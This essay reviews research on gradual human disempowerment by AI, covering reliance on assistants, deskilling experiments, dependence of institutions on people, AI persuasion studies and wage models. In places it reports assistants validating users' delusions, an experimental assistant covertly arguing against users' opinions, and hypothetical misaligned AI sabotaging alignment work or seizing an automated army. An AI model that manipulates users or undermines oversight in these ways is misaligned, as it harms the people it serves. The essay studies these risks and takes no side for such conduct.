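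High reliance is not always a loss, either. The model leaves out people who use advice without obeying it, such as a driver who infers from a recommended detour that there is traffic ahead and takes a different detour. An adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen does no harm, yet the person's guarantee still shrinks as reliance grows. Similarly, the hospital whose agents do as it asks does well, but it would have little protection if they stopped.

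### Reliance in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

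A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential is severe when an assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, which could distort the user's view of reality. It is also severe when a user says they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance, which could distort their value judgements, or hands over many decisions in different parts of life, which could distort their actions. Another Claude model rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale.

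Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At the paper's illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

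Some conversations also showed signs that the potential had turned into harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action at odds with their values. Some users, for example, sent a message that the assistant had written for them and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". These rates probably understate the harm, because most people who regret a message don't return to the same conversation to say so.

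Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the mix of people who leave them may have changed. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, which would leave emotional conversations as a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

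Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than usual. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance brings approval, but it doesn't show that reliance caused the higher ratings. Ratings were lower than usual when users had acted against their values, perhaps because they often expressed regret in those conversations. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they had not noticed. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing its highest-scoring answers did not change the share of such replies much.

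The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. It therefore can't show whether individual users come to rely on the AI more as they keep using it, for example by first asking for directions, then for career advice and eventually for permission to shower. Showing that would require following the same people over time.

It also exposes a problem with defining influence as the effect of what people want. Suppose an assistant persuades a user to want a confrontation with his brother and then writes the angry letter he asks for. The user seems to have influence over the assistant because it responded to what he wanted, but that want came partly from the assistant. Oberman leaves such changes in what people want to future work, and most models of human influence take people's wants as given.

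### Whether lost skill comes back

Sharma and colleagues do not treat every lost skill as disempowerment. People who forget how to navigate by the stars and use satellite navigation instead may still live exactly as they wish. Losing a skill reduces people's influence mainly when they need it to judge what an agent does or to take back the work. Oberman's model leaves out the loss of such skills, and neither the cap nor the reset would restore them.

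Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model human cognitive capacity H, the quality of the data that people and AI produce, Q, and the capability of AI models, M. With the control relations written out, their equations are:

H′ = a·(1 − u) − b·u·H + r

Q′ = c·H − d·α·u·M + q

M′ = e·Q − f·β·α·u·M + m

A prime marks a rate of change. The letter u is the share, from 0 to 1, of thinking that people offload to AI. People gain capacity from the thinking they still do and lose it through offloading. Capable people improve the data, AI-generated content degrades it, and better data improves the next models. The terms r, q and m stand for outside help, such as education, careful data selection, and technical innovation. The other letters are positive constants.

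For any fixed level of offloading above zero, human capacity settles at

H = (a·(1 − u) + r) / (b·u)

Capacity declines if it starts above this level and grows if it starts below. With invented values of a = b = 1 and r = 0, it settles at 1 when people offload half their thinking (u = 0.5) and at 0.25 when they offload four-fifths (u = 0.8). If offloading returns to a half, capacity climbs back to 1, even from zero, because past declines do not enter the equation. More education can restore capacity without any fall in offloading. For example, raising r to 0.6 while u stays at 0.8 brings capacity back to 1. Data quality and model capability also recover once capacity and offloading have returned to their old levels.

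With u fixed, Wu and colleagues' equations as written are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is stable for every u above zero. More offloading gradually worsens that equilibrium, without a tipping point. This contradicts their claim that beyond a critical level of offloading the good outcome loses stability and the system moves to a degenerate one. In the simulation, they place the critical level where data quality changes most abruptly, which is different from a loss of stability.

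The equation for H also contains neither Q nor M. In this model, people affect AI through the data, but more capable AI affects people only if it leads them to offload more. The equations don't include that link, because the modeller sets u directly. People's recovery therefore depends on whether they can offload less, which the model does not address. For example, a worker whose employer expects AI-assisted speed may not be free to do so.

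Recovery is less certain in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). The model separates fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge and skills. Reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, which in turn helps them reason. Without AI, fluid intelligence settles at about 88 and crystallised intelligence at about 105 on an IQ-like scale. AI can strengthen or weaken each of these links, and can speed up or slow the fading of each ability. Its effect grows as it becomes more capable relative to people.

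In one set of cases, AI wears down reasoning with strength n but increases reasoning's contribution to knowledge with strength p. The authors express both strengths relative to the values without AI. Both abilities decline if p is less than n, and both gain if p is more than about 1.89 times n. In between, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. With n at 0.5, for example:

| p | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
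|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 points | −4.1 points |
| 0.70 | −2.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 1.20 | +2.3 points | +12.2 points |

The figure 1.89 comes from the strength of the links and the rates of fading without AI, so it stays the same however capable AI becomes. Presumably p would be high for an AI tutor that made students do more of the reasoning themselves and low for a program that wrote their essays.

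If AI's effects on people disappeared completely, both abilities would eventually return to their original levels from any starting point. People would close about two-thirds of any gap in roughly 20 years, though this speed is largely an assumption, set by the numbers chosen for the model.

The model produces a tipping point when AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge strongly enough. Let K be the part of AI's capability that does not depend on human ability. As K rises, people's reasoning and knowledge settle at lower levels, and above 11.98 they no longer settle anywhere in the meaningful range. Between 8.84 and 11.98 there is also an unstable balance below the stable one. Suppose K passes 11.98 for some years and then returns to about 11.5. People recover if their abilities are still well above the unstable balance, which is at 45 for reasoning and 21 for knowledge. If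 their abilities have fallen well below it, they keep declining even though K is back under 11.98. Recovery would then need a larger reduction in K or outside help in rebuilding skills.

Even people who will recover may do so very slowly. Closing about two-thirds of a small gap takes 28 years when K is 2 below the tipping point. When K is only 0.005 below, it takes 431 years, which is so slow that no institution could tell it from a permanent loss.

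Jolakoski and colleagues did not fit AI's effects to data, and the collapse requires a strong effect. If AI acts only on the link from reasoning to knowledge, its effect at full strength must be at least 1.23 times the link itself, so that better reasoning would eventually leave people knowing less. Their example uses a factor of 1.5. The stable state disappears before the link reverses, while the link still has about a third of its normal strength, but the example still relies on an effect that nobody has observed. The model is also incomplete as an account of influence, because it tracks how well people think rather than what they control.

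### Experiments on unaided skill

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse unaided decisions than one would have made without ever receiving assistance. Measuring it requires a comparison group that never had the AI. If people do worse when their AI is taken away, they may have lost only its help and none of their own skill.

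*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments of this type with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had lost the AI solved 57% of them and the other group 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The group that had lost the AI also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%.

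Part of that gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass this test by copying from the AI. The second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, probably gives a better estimate because it used a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

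How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, participants who said they mainly asked the AI for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI, and those who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who ignored it may have been more motivated. Participants also had no financial reason to try hard, and a session lasted about 15 minutes.

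Jolakoski and colleagues describe a longer trial with similar results, a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in mathematics practice by about 48%, but those students then scored 17% below the control group in an exam without it. Another group, which used a version with guardrails for learning, gained even more in practice and showed no significant deficit in the exam. In programming, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports Shen and Tamkin's finding that people who had access to AI while using an unfamiliar software library mastered the library less well.

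Other studies found no harm, or even a benefit. Participants in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) worked on a business problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Earlier AI use did not hurt anyone's performance, and it modestly helped less educated participants. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped people while they had it, but detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning afterwards. Fan (2026) notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that results of controlled studies vary substantially with the design of the interaction. Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement between studies, as they did in Turkey.

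Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. But people who find puzzles difficult are more likely to ask for help, so the raw difference could exist without any loss of skill.

The most widely discussed workplace evidence has a similar weakness. Before several hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopy, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure did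 not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI.

Institutions can at least find out who still has a skill by testing people without AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website that does not prevent AI use, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds admit programmers who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. An employer who sees only work submitted from home can't tell whether a programmer could have written it alone.

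None of these studies shows a lasting loss across a population. Fan argues that current measurements cannot establish whether one is happening, because records of AI use show people applying skills they already have and contain little evidence of whether anyone is learning new ones. Societies have historically recovered from technological change by training new people. The doctors in the colonoscopy study trained before the AI was introduced, and if their skills did slip, practice might restore them. A hospital that wanted to take the work back from AI in 30 years would depend on doctors who had trained with it from the start.

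## Dependence: whether institutions serve people because they need them

The Stockholm café cannot run without baristas, so it has to offer hours and wages that some of them will accept. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end this kind of dependence throughout economies, states and cultures, and they expect people to lose influence as a result.

### The argument in six premises

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

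1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work, money and consent.
2. AI will become able to replace people in almost all the roles that create this need.
3. Competition rewards the firms, politicians and governments that replace people.
4. As the need for people shrinks, deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken too.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes losses in the others more likely.
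6. The combined loss may become so great that people can never reverse it.

The word "partly" in the first premise matters a lot, because if elections and courts are the main reason a government stays responsive, people could become economically useless and still keep most of their influence. According to the fourth premise, however, elections and courts work as well as they do because governments need the people who use them, so they would work less well if that need disappeared.

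### Economies, states and cultures

People influence an economy mainly by working and buying. Suppose a clerk costs $5,000 a month and an AI system that does the same work costs $1,000. With $10,000 a month, a firm that keeps one clerk can also run five AI systems, while a rival with no clerks can run ten. The rival gets the output of ten workers instead of six, so investors will prefer it. Clerks who are replaced can no longer exert influence by refusing to work, and unless other income replaces their wages, they also lose much of their influence over what shops sell.

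Owners feel the pressure later. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in its summary of Kulveit and colleagues, imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the legal right to decide, but using it now loses shareholders money.

A state's taxpayers, officials and soldiers can all refuse to cooperate. In Manila in 1986, soldiers refused to attack the crowds protecting a group of rebel officers, and President Marcos fled the country. A government with an automated army would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders, and it could raise most of its revenue from a few AI companies. Elections might continue, but a president who ignored the result would have less reason to fear that people would refuse to cooperate.

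Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Songs, religions and ideologies have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members had no children, dwindled from several thousand to a handful. If AI systems can write a movement's books, recruit for it and earn its money, the movement can spread without keeping its members alive and solvent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes criticizing the paper, accepts this point.

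### How one loss could lead to another

People usually correct one institution with the help of another, so losing influence over several at once is more dangerous than losing it over one. Suppose a country's banks and insurers replace most of their clerks with AI. The clerks can no longer put pressure on them by striking. The government could require a person to review every rejected insurance claim, but income tax receipts have fallen, taxes on a handful of AI companies now pay for the schools, and the finance minister is afraid of driving those companies abroad.

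Voters could choose a different government, but the companies can spend far more than the former clerks on arguing their case, and many voters get their news from an assistant that one of the companies runs. The proposed rule fails, and the next industry to replace its staff faces weaker opposition.

Whether such a chain gets out of hand depends on the strength of its links, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Let L be the share of influence that people have lost in each of the three systems. AI causes a direct loss, d, in each system every year, and each system's loss spills over into each of the other two with strength k. If people can otherwise make good last year's losses, then:

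next L = d + 2·k·L

With d at 0.1 and k at 0.2, the loss settles at about 0.17, so the spillovers increase it by two-thirds. With k at 0.4, it settles at 0.5. With k at 0.5, it never settles, and people who start with full influence have none after ten years.

Whether the loss lasts also depends on k. If d later drops to zero, L shrinks by a fifth each year when k is 0.4, stays constant when k is 0.5, and keeps growing when k is 0.6. So losses can reinforce one another without becoming total or permanent, which would require each unit of loss to cause at least one more unit elsewhere.

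Spillovers can also help people. If layoffs in banking bring angry voters to the polls, k may be negative. At k = −0.1, the loss settles at about 0.08, less than AI caused directly. Nobody has measured anything like k, and the case for the fifth premise rests on plausible examples of wealth shaping politics and culture. These examples make it likely that k is sometimes positive, but they are weak evidence on whether it reaches 0.5.

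### States that live on oil

Some governments already need their people less than others do. A state with large oil fields can fund itself with a small workforce and low taxes. If dependence makes governments responsive, oil states should be less responsive to their people. Political scientists call this the political resource curse, and Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, counts hundreds of studies of it since 2001.

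An earlier version of that review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2014) statistically combined the results of earlier studies and found a "nontrivial negative association" between oil and democracy worldwide. But the association varied notably between regions and with countries' economic and political institutions, so a single global figure would be of limited use for understanding any one country.

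It is also hard to show that oil is the cause. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it failed to build other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. They reached the same conclusion in 2011 with data from 1800 to 2006.

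Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data. They agreed there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the oil income until governments in developing countries seized control of it in the 1970s. Lall, who used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, also found a negative effect only after that change. Other political scientists still think the apparent global pattern comes from particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

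If Andersen and Ross are right, their result supports a more specific form of Kulveit and colleagues' first premise. Having oil did little harm until the government received the money from it. For AI, the corresponding questions are who collects the income from automated work and whether a government could fund itself from that income without asking its citizens for anything.

*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* also gives exceptions, listing Norway, Canada and Denmark as major producers that are stable democracies. It cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their peers, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. The evidence for a curse is mostly about dictatorships that survive, and much less about established democracies that collapse. It therefore supports the claim that people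 struggle to gain influence over a government that doesn't need them more strongly than the claim that they would lose influence they already have.

No oil state fully tests the argument, because oil states still need their people. Norway taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as nurses, teachers and soldiers. Even a monarchy that collects no income tax needs police officers who will obey orders. An AI-run state might need none of these people, so the effect of oil could greatly understate the effect of AI. The effect of oil could also overstate that of AI, since oil income often went to governments that had never answered to voters.

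### People whom nobody needs, and people whom everybody needs

Many states spend heavily on people who produce nothing and never will, such as patients with advanced dementia. They pay little tax, rarely vote and cannot strike. Such spending would be hard to explain if institutions served only the people they needed.

A defender of the argument can reply that the patients have relatives who work and vote, and that every voter might one day need the same care. On this view, people who still have influence protect those who are dependent, and nobody would be left to do so if everybody became unnecessary at about the same time. The reply is reasonable, but if it is right, sympathy and foresight direct a great deal of public money. People would still have both after losing their jobs, though they might lose the power to act on them.

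Institutions also hardly serve some people they badly need. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers for centuries. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants do most of the work but cannot vote, and an employer can usually replace any one of them. Citizens there are much less necessary to the economy but live far better. Being needed seems to give people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate, preferably together.

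Even in a rich democracy full of workers and taxpayers, ordinary people's influence may be weaker than the first premise suggests. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Other researchers dispute how much this shows, because average and affluent Americans want the same thing on most questions. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that AI threatens whatever service present institutions provide, not that those institutions are just. But if that service never depended much on ordinary people's influence, people have less to lose to AI.

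### Whether owners would lose control too

The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that a small, very rich group of people would still control the economy. When human wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The paper considers a future in which everybody loses power, even though engineers have solved alignment, about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

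The disagreement is about what competition rewards. Suppose the founders of company A tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The founders of company B give the same instruction but insist on deciding what the company eventually does with its power. If B's founders had to approve every step, B would be too slow to compete. But if they trust their AI, they can let it work at full speed and keep only the final say, which puts B at almost no disadvantage. Competition would then push people out of the work, but the AI would still pursue their goals.

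That answer depends on how much time B loses making sure that its AI deserves trust. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and whoever is ahead wins everything. B starts with a 1/2 chance of winning. Stopping for one month to test its AI lowers that chance to 1/3, two months lowers it to 1/6, and three months lowers it to zero. If B only ever needs one round of testing, cautious founders often survive. If every new generation of AI needs another round, cautious founders eventually lose to people who didn't test.

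The critic also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China would let this happen, because they could ask honest AI advisers what was coming and are few enough to make a deal. Kulveit answers that heads of government and chief executives are less free than they look, since they keep their positions largely by doing what the state or company requires. A co-author has compared today's owners to England's landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others.

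The critic's own attempt to strengthen the argument may be the most convincing version of it. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and people adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control because handing over control is profitable. Those who disapprove start fewer companies and use less AI, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. Owners who care about keeping control therefore have less influence each year, even though no owner loses control against their will.

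### Can AI change what people want?

Owners and customers would keep little real influence if AI shaped their wishes. The critic expects people to resist this as consumers, because those with money will decide which films, articles and songs succeed even if AI produces most of them. The critic also expects people who choose badly to visibly do badly, so that others copy those who flourish. Kulveit objects that such economic answers ignore where people's preferences come from. In 2026, several large experiments measured how far AI can shift those preferences.

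*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest persuasive advantage of AI over people. People in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI shifted ratings by about 13 points. Randomly chosen members of the public shifted them by 5, professional canvassers by 7, and elite competitive debaters by 8, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In a separate test, the AI increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

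The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it put about 37 checkable claims into each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling the two apart. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

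*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in all these studies, researchers paid people to sit through an attempt at persuasion. In ordinary life, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will probably not stay for a debate on immigration.

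Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily use. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The other users had the normal assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

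On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect from the hidden persuasion, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Part of the reason is that the assistant rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions also had little effect. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building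 up.

Users of the persuasive assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. This is a balancing feedback, since a company that pushes its opinions harder risks losing customers. This feedback might be weaker where people have few other assistants to choose from.

For the premise about culture, the study is good evidence against one fear, that a company could quietly change millions of users' opinions by editing a few lines of instructions. But it covers only one low-profile issue and a deliberately restrained assistant, and Velez and colleagues note that training a model to persuade could make it more effective. More importantly, both groups used an AI assistant for twelve weeks, so comparing them can't reveal any influence that all such assistants share, perhaps on how people write or what they consider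 a sensible opinion. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will come to produce most of culture over decades, and an eight-week experiment can't settle whether that concern is justified.

The persuaders in all of these experiments were also following human instructions, so the results are better evidence of how some people could use AI to gain influence over others than of how people as a whole could lose influence.

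### Assistants that are loyal to their users

If companies can use AI to persuade people, people might defend themselves with AI of their own. A loyal assistant could read the small print, check a minister's figures and warn a shareholder that a proposed reform would hand control of the company to its software. On the optimistic view, such assistants nearly solve the problem, because people who own companies or hold office would not knowingly vote themselves out of power. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests.

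Kulveit does not think personal AI assistants would be enough, because companies and governments would have AI too. Someone who sues a large company today faces more lawyers, but those lawyers are human and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. In future, a cheap assistant might face a system with vastly more computing power. The company's systems could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal assistants would serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state that aims to strengthen its citizens.

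Unequal computing power probably matters more in some disputes than in others. It gives an insurer little advantage when the claim is for a broken window, but it might decide a tax case with ten thousand documents. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lost its whole advantage when it had to write briefly and slowly, so limits on how much each side may submit, like the page limits in some courts, could help the weaker side. Kulveit's research group began experiments in which AI systems bargained with one another, but cut them back almost to nothing for lack of funding.

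An assistant's loyalty also depends on its supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everybody had equal access to the best models, the developers could still decide which positions the models argue for. An honest assistant might tell a user that citizens were losing control of the government, but refuse to help with any protest that broke the law.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

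Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, the conference version of the paper, that these processes "could lead to an effectively irreversible loss" of influence. Their reason is that each loss takes away some of the money, votes or public attention that people would need to reverse it. This makes recovery harder and permanent loss plausible, but it doesn't show that recovery would become impossible. To show that, they would need to establish either that the spillovers are strong enough to sustain the loss without any further push from AI, or that people would permanently lose some means of recovery.

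An automated army is perhaps the clearest example of how people could permanently lose a means of recovering influence. Many dictators have fallen because soldiers refused to shoot, which machines that obeyed every order would never do. But a dictator who commanded those machines would still have influence. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, the dictator would also have to lose control of the army, and that requires misaligned AI or some further process that the argument would need to include.

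*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that if people lose influence slowly, they will have time to understand the problem and AI to help them solve it. The case for gradual disempowerment is strongest if AI is slightly misaligned, but the critic doubts that such a state would last. AI systems that were aligned enough would help correct the remaining faults, while less aligned ones might sabotage the work, which would be a more familiar danger. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also challenges gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power.

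Time helps only if people notice the problem and want to stop it. In the sequence 80,000 Hours describes, the first firms and politicians to rely on AI succeed, and signs of trouble appear only after their competitors have copied them. By then, a government that wanted to reverse course would have to persuade voters to give up services that worked well to regain influence that most of them had not missed.

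## Bargaining power: whether people keep a share once AI needs them less

To win back influence, people need leverage, which means being able to withhold something from the other side, or make it worse off, if the two fail to agree. The baristas in Stockholm have a little leverage because the café can't make coffee without them. Many people hope that AI will always need humanity in the same way, and so will have to treat people well.

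In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni argues against several versions of the hope that people will keep their influence. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson expects workers to keep bargaining power in markets and politics while they remain indispensable to production. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks people's care for other people gives humans a lasting advantage over AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate because humans set its goals, an argument that depends less on people being needed.

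### Comparative advantage

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. The argument is based on comparative advantage, which someone has in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

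In Smith's AI example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. Using the computing power as a doctor would give up $1,000 of value, so it makes sense to leave that work to the human, even though the human produces a fifth as much.

The argument depends on a limit on AI that does not apply equally to people, and Smith proposes computing power. Smith thinks making it cheaper does not remove the limit, because a society with more AI is richer and finds more valuable uses for AI.

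But comparative advantage sets no lower limit on wages. If an appointment with the human doctor is worth a fifth of one with the AI, a fifth of the AI's computing power could replace it. When all of that computing power costs $2,000, a fifth costs $400, so the doctor can charge the full $200. If the price fell to $500, a fifth would cost $100, and the doctor could charge no more than that.

Smith also describes an exception: if companies can make more computing power simply by using more energy, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford food. Smith doubts this will happen soon, because chip factories are expensive for reasons that have little to do with energy, and expects most governments to intervene if it does. In a 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith uses this possibility to argue for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. The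 optimistic outcome therefore depends partly on people still having enough influence to impose that limit.

### Wages when AI can do all the work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what happens to wages if computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Food and energy production are likely examples. If people did all the farming and AI did everything else, the rest of the economy would grow until extra food was worth far more than any other extra output, and owners of computing power would move it into farming. In the long run, AI therefore takes part in all bottleneck work. People may still do some non-bottleneck work, such as live performance, without AI.

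In either case, a wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. That cost settles at a positive level, so wages do too, but total income grows with the number of computers. Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of computing power. Workers earn half of all income when computers supply another 100 units, but 1% when computers supply 9,900, though their wages still buy the same goods.

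The effect on workers' bargaining power is much worse than the effect on wages. A strike by half the workforce would cut output by a quarter when there are 100 units of computing power, but by only half a percent when there are 9,900.

Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Any group of workers could in principle leave and produce things the old way, so an efficient economy must pay them at least what they would make by leaving. That reasoning fails if land or energy is scarce, because the group would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, though this mainly benefits people who own land.

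Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier-sounding result. In their model, production combines many tasks that all need doing, and machines can do a growing share of them. The following figures come from putting one of their examples into their formula, with ten times as much machinery as labour and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage | Total output |
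|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 88% | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 |

At first automation helps workers, who can concentrate on the tasks that still need them. Later, too many workers compete for the tasks that remain. As the share of tasks automated rises from 82% to 91%, output grows by about a third while the wage falls by 85%.

The table holds the amount of machinery fixed. If people save and build more machines, wages can recover as long as some tasks still require humans, and they can rise forever if enough such tasks remain. Once machines can do every task, wages collapse however much people save. But Korinek and Suh find that wages would keep growing even then if society reserved enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for humans.

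The two results are closer than they look. Restrepo compares wages under full automation with wages in an economy that has no computing power. In the table, too, the final wage is no lower than the first. Wages there collapse from a peak that workers reached with the help of machines, and today's workers already have many machines.

### What employment figures can show

Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because the labour force shrank, by about 178,000 in the month and a million over the year. Over the year, hourly wages rose 3% while prices rose 3.7%. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

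We can learn little from the U.S. economy's loss of 6,000 jobs in November, which is tiny compared with other monthly changes that year. Those ranged from a loss of 156,000 to a gain of 214,000 (Brown, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics called employment "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026).

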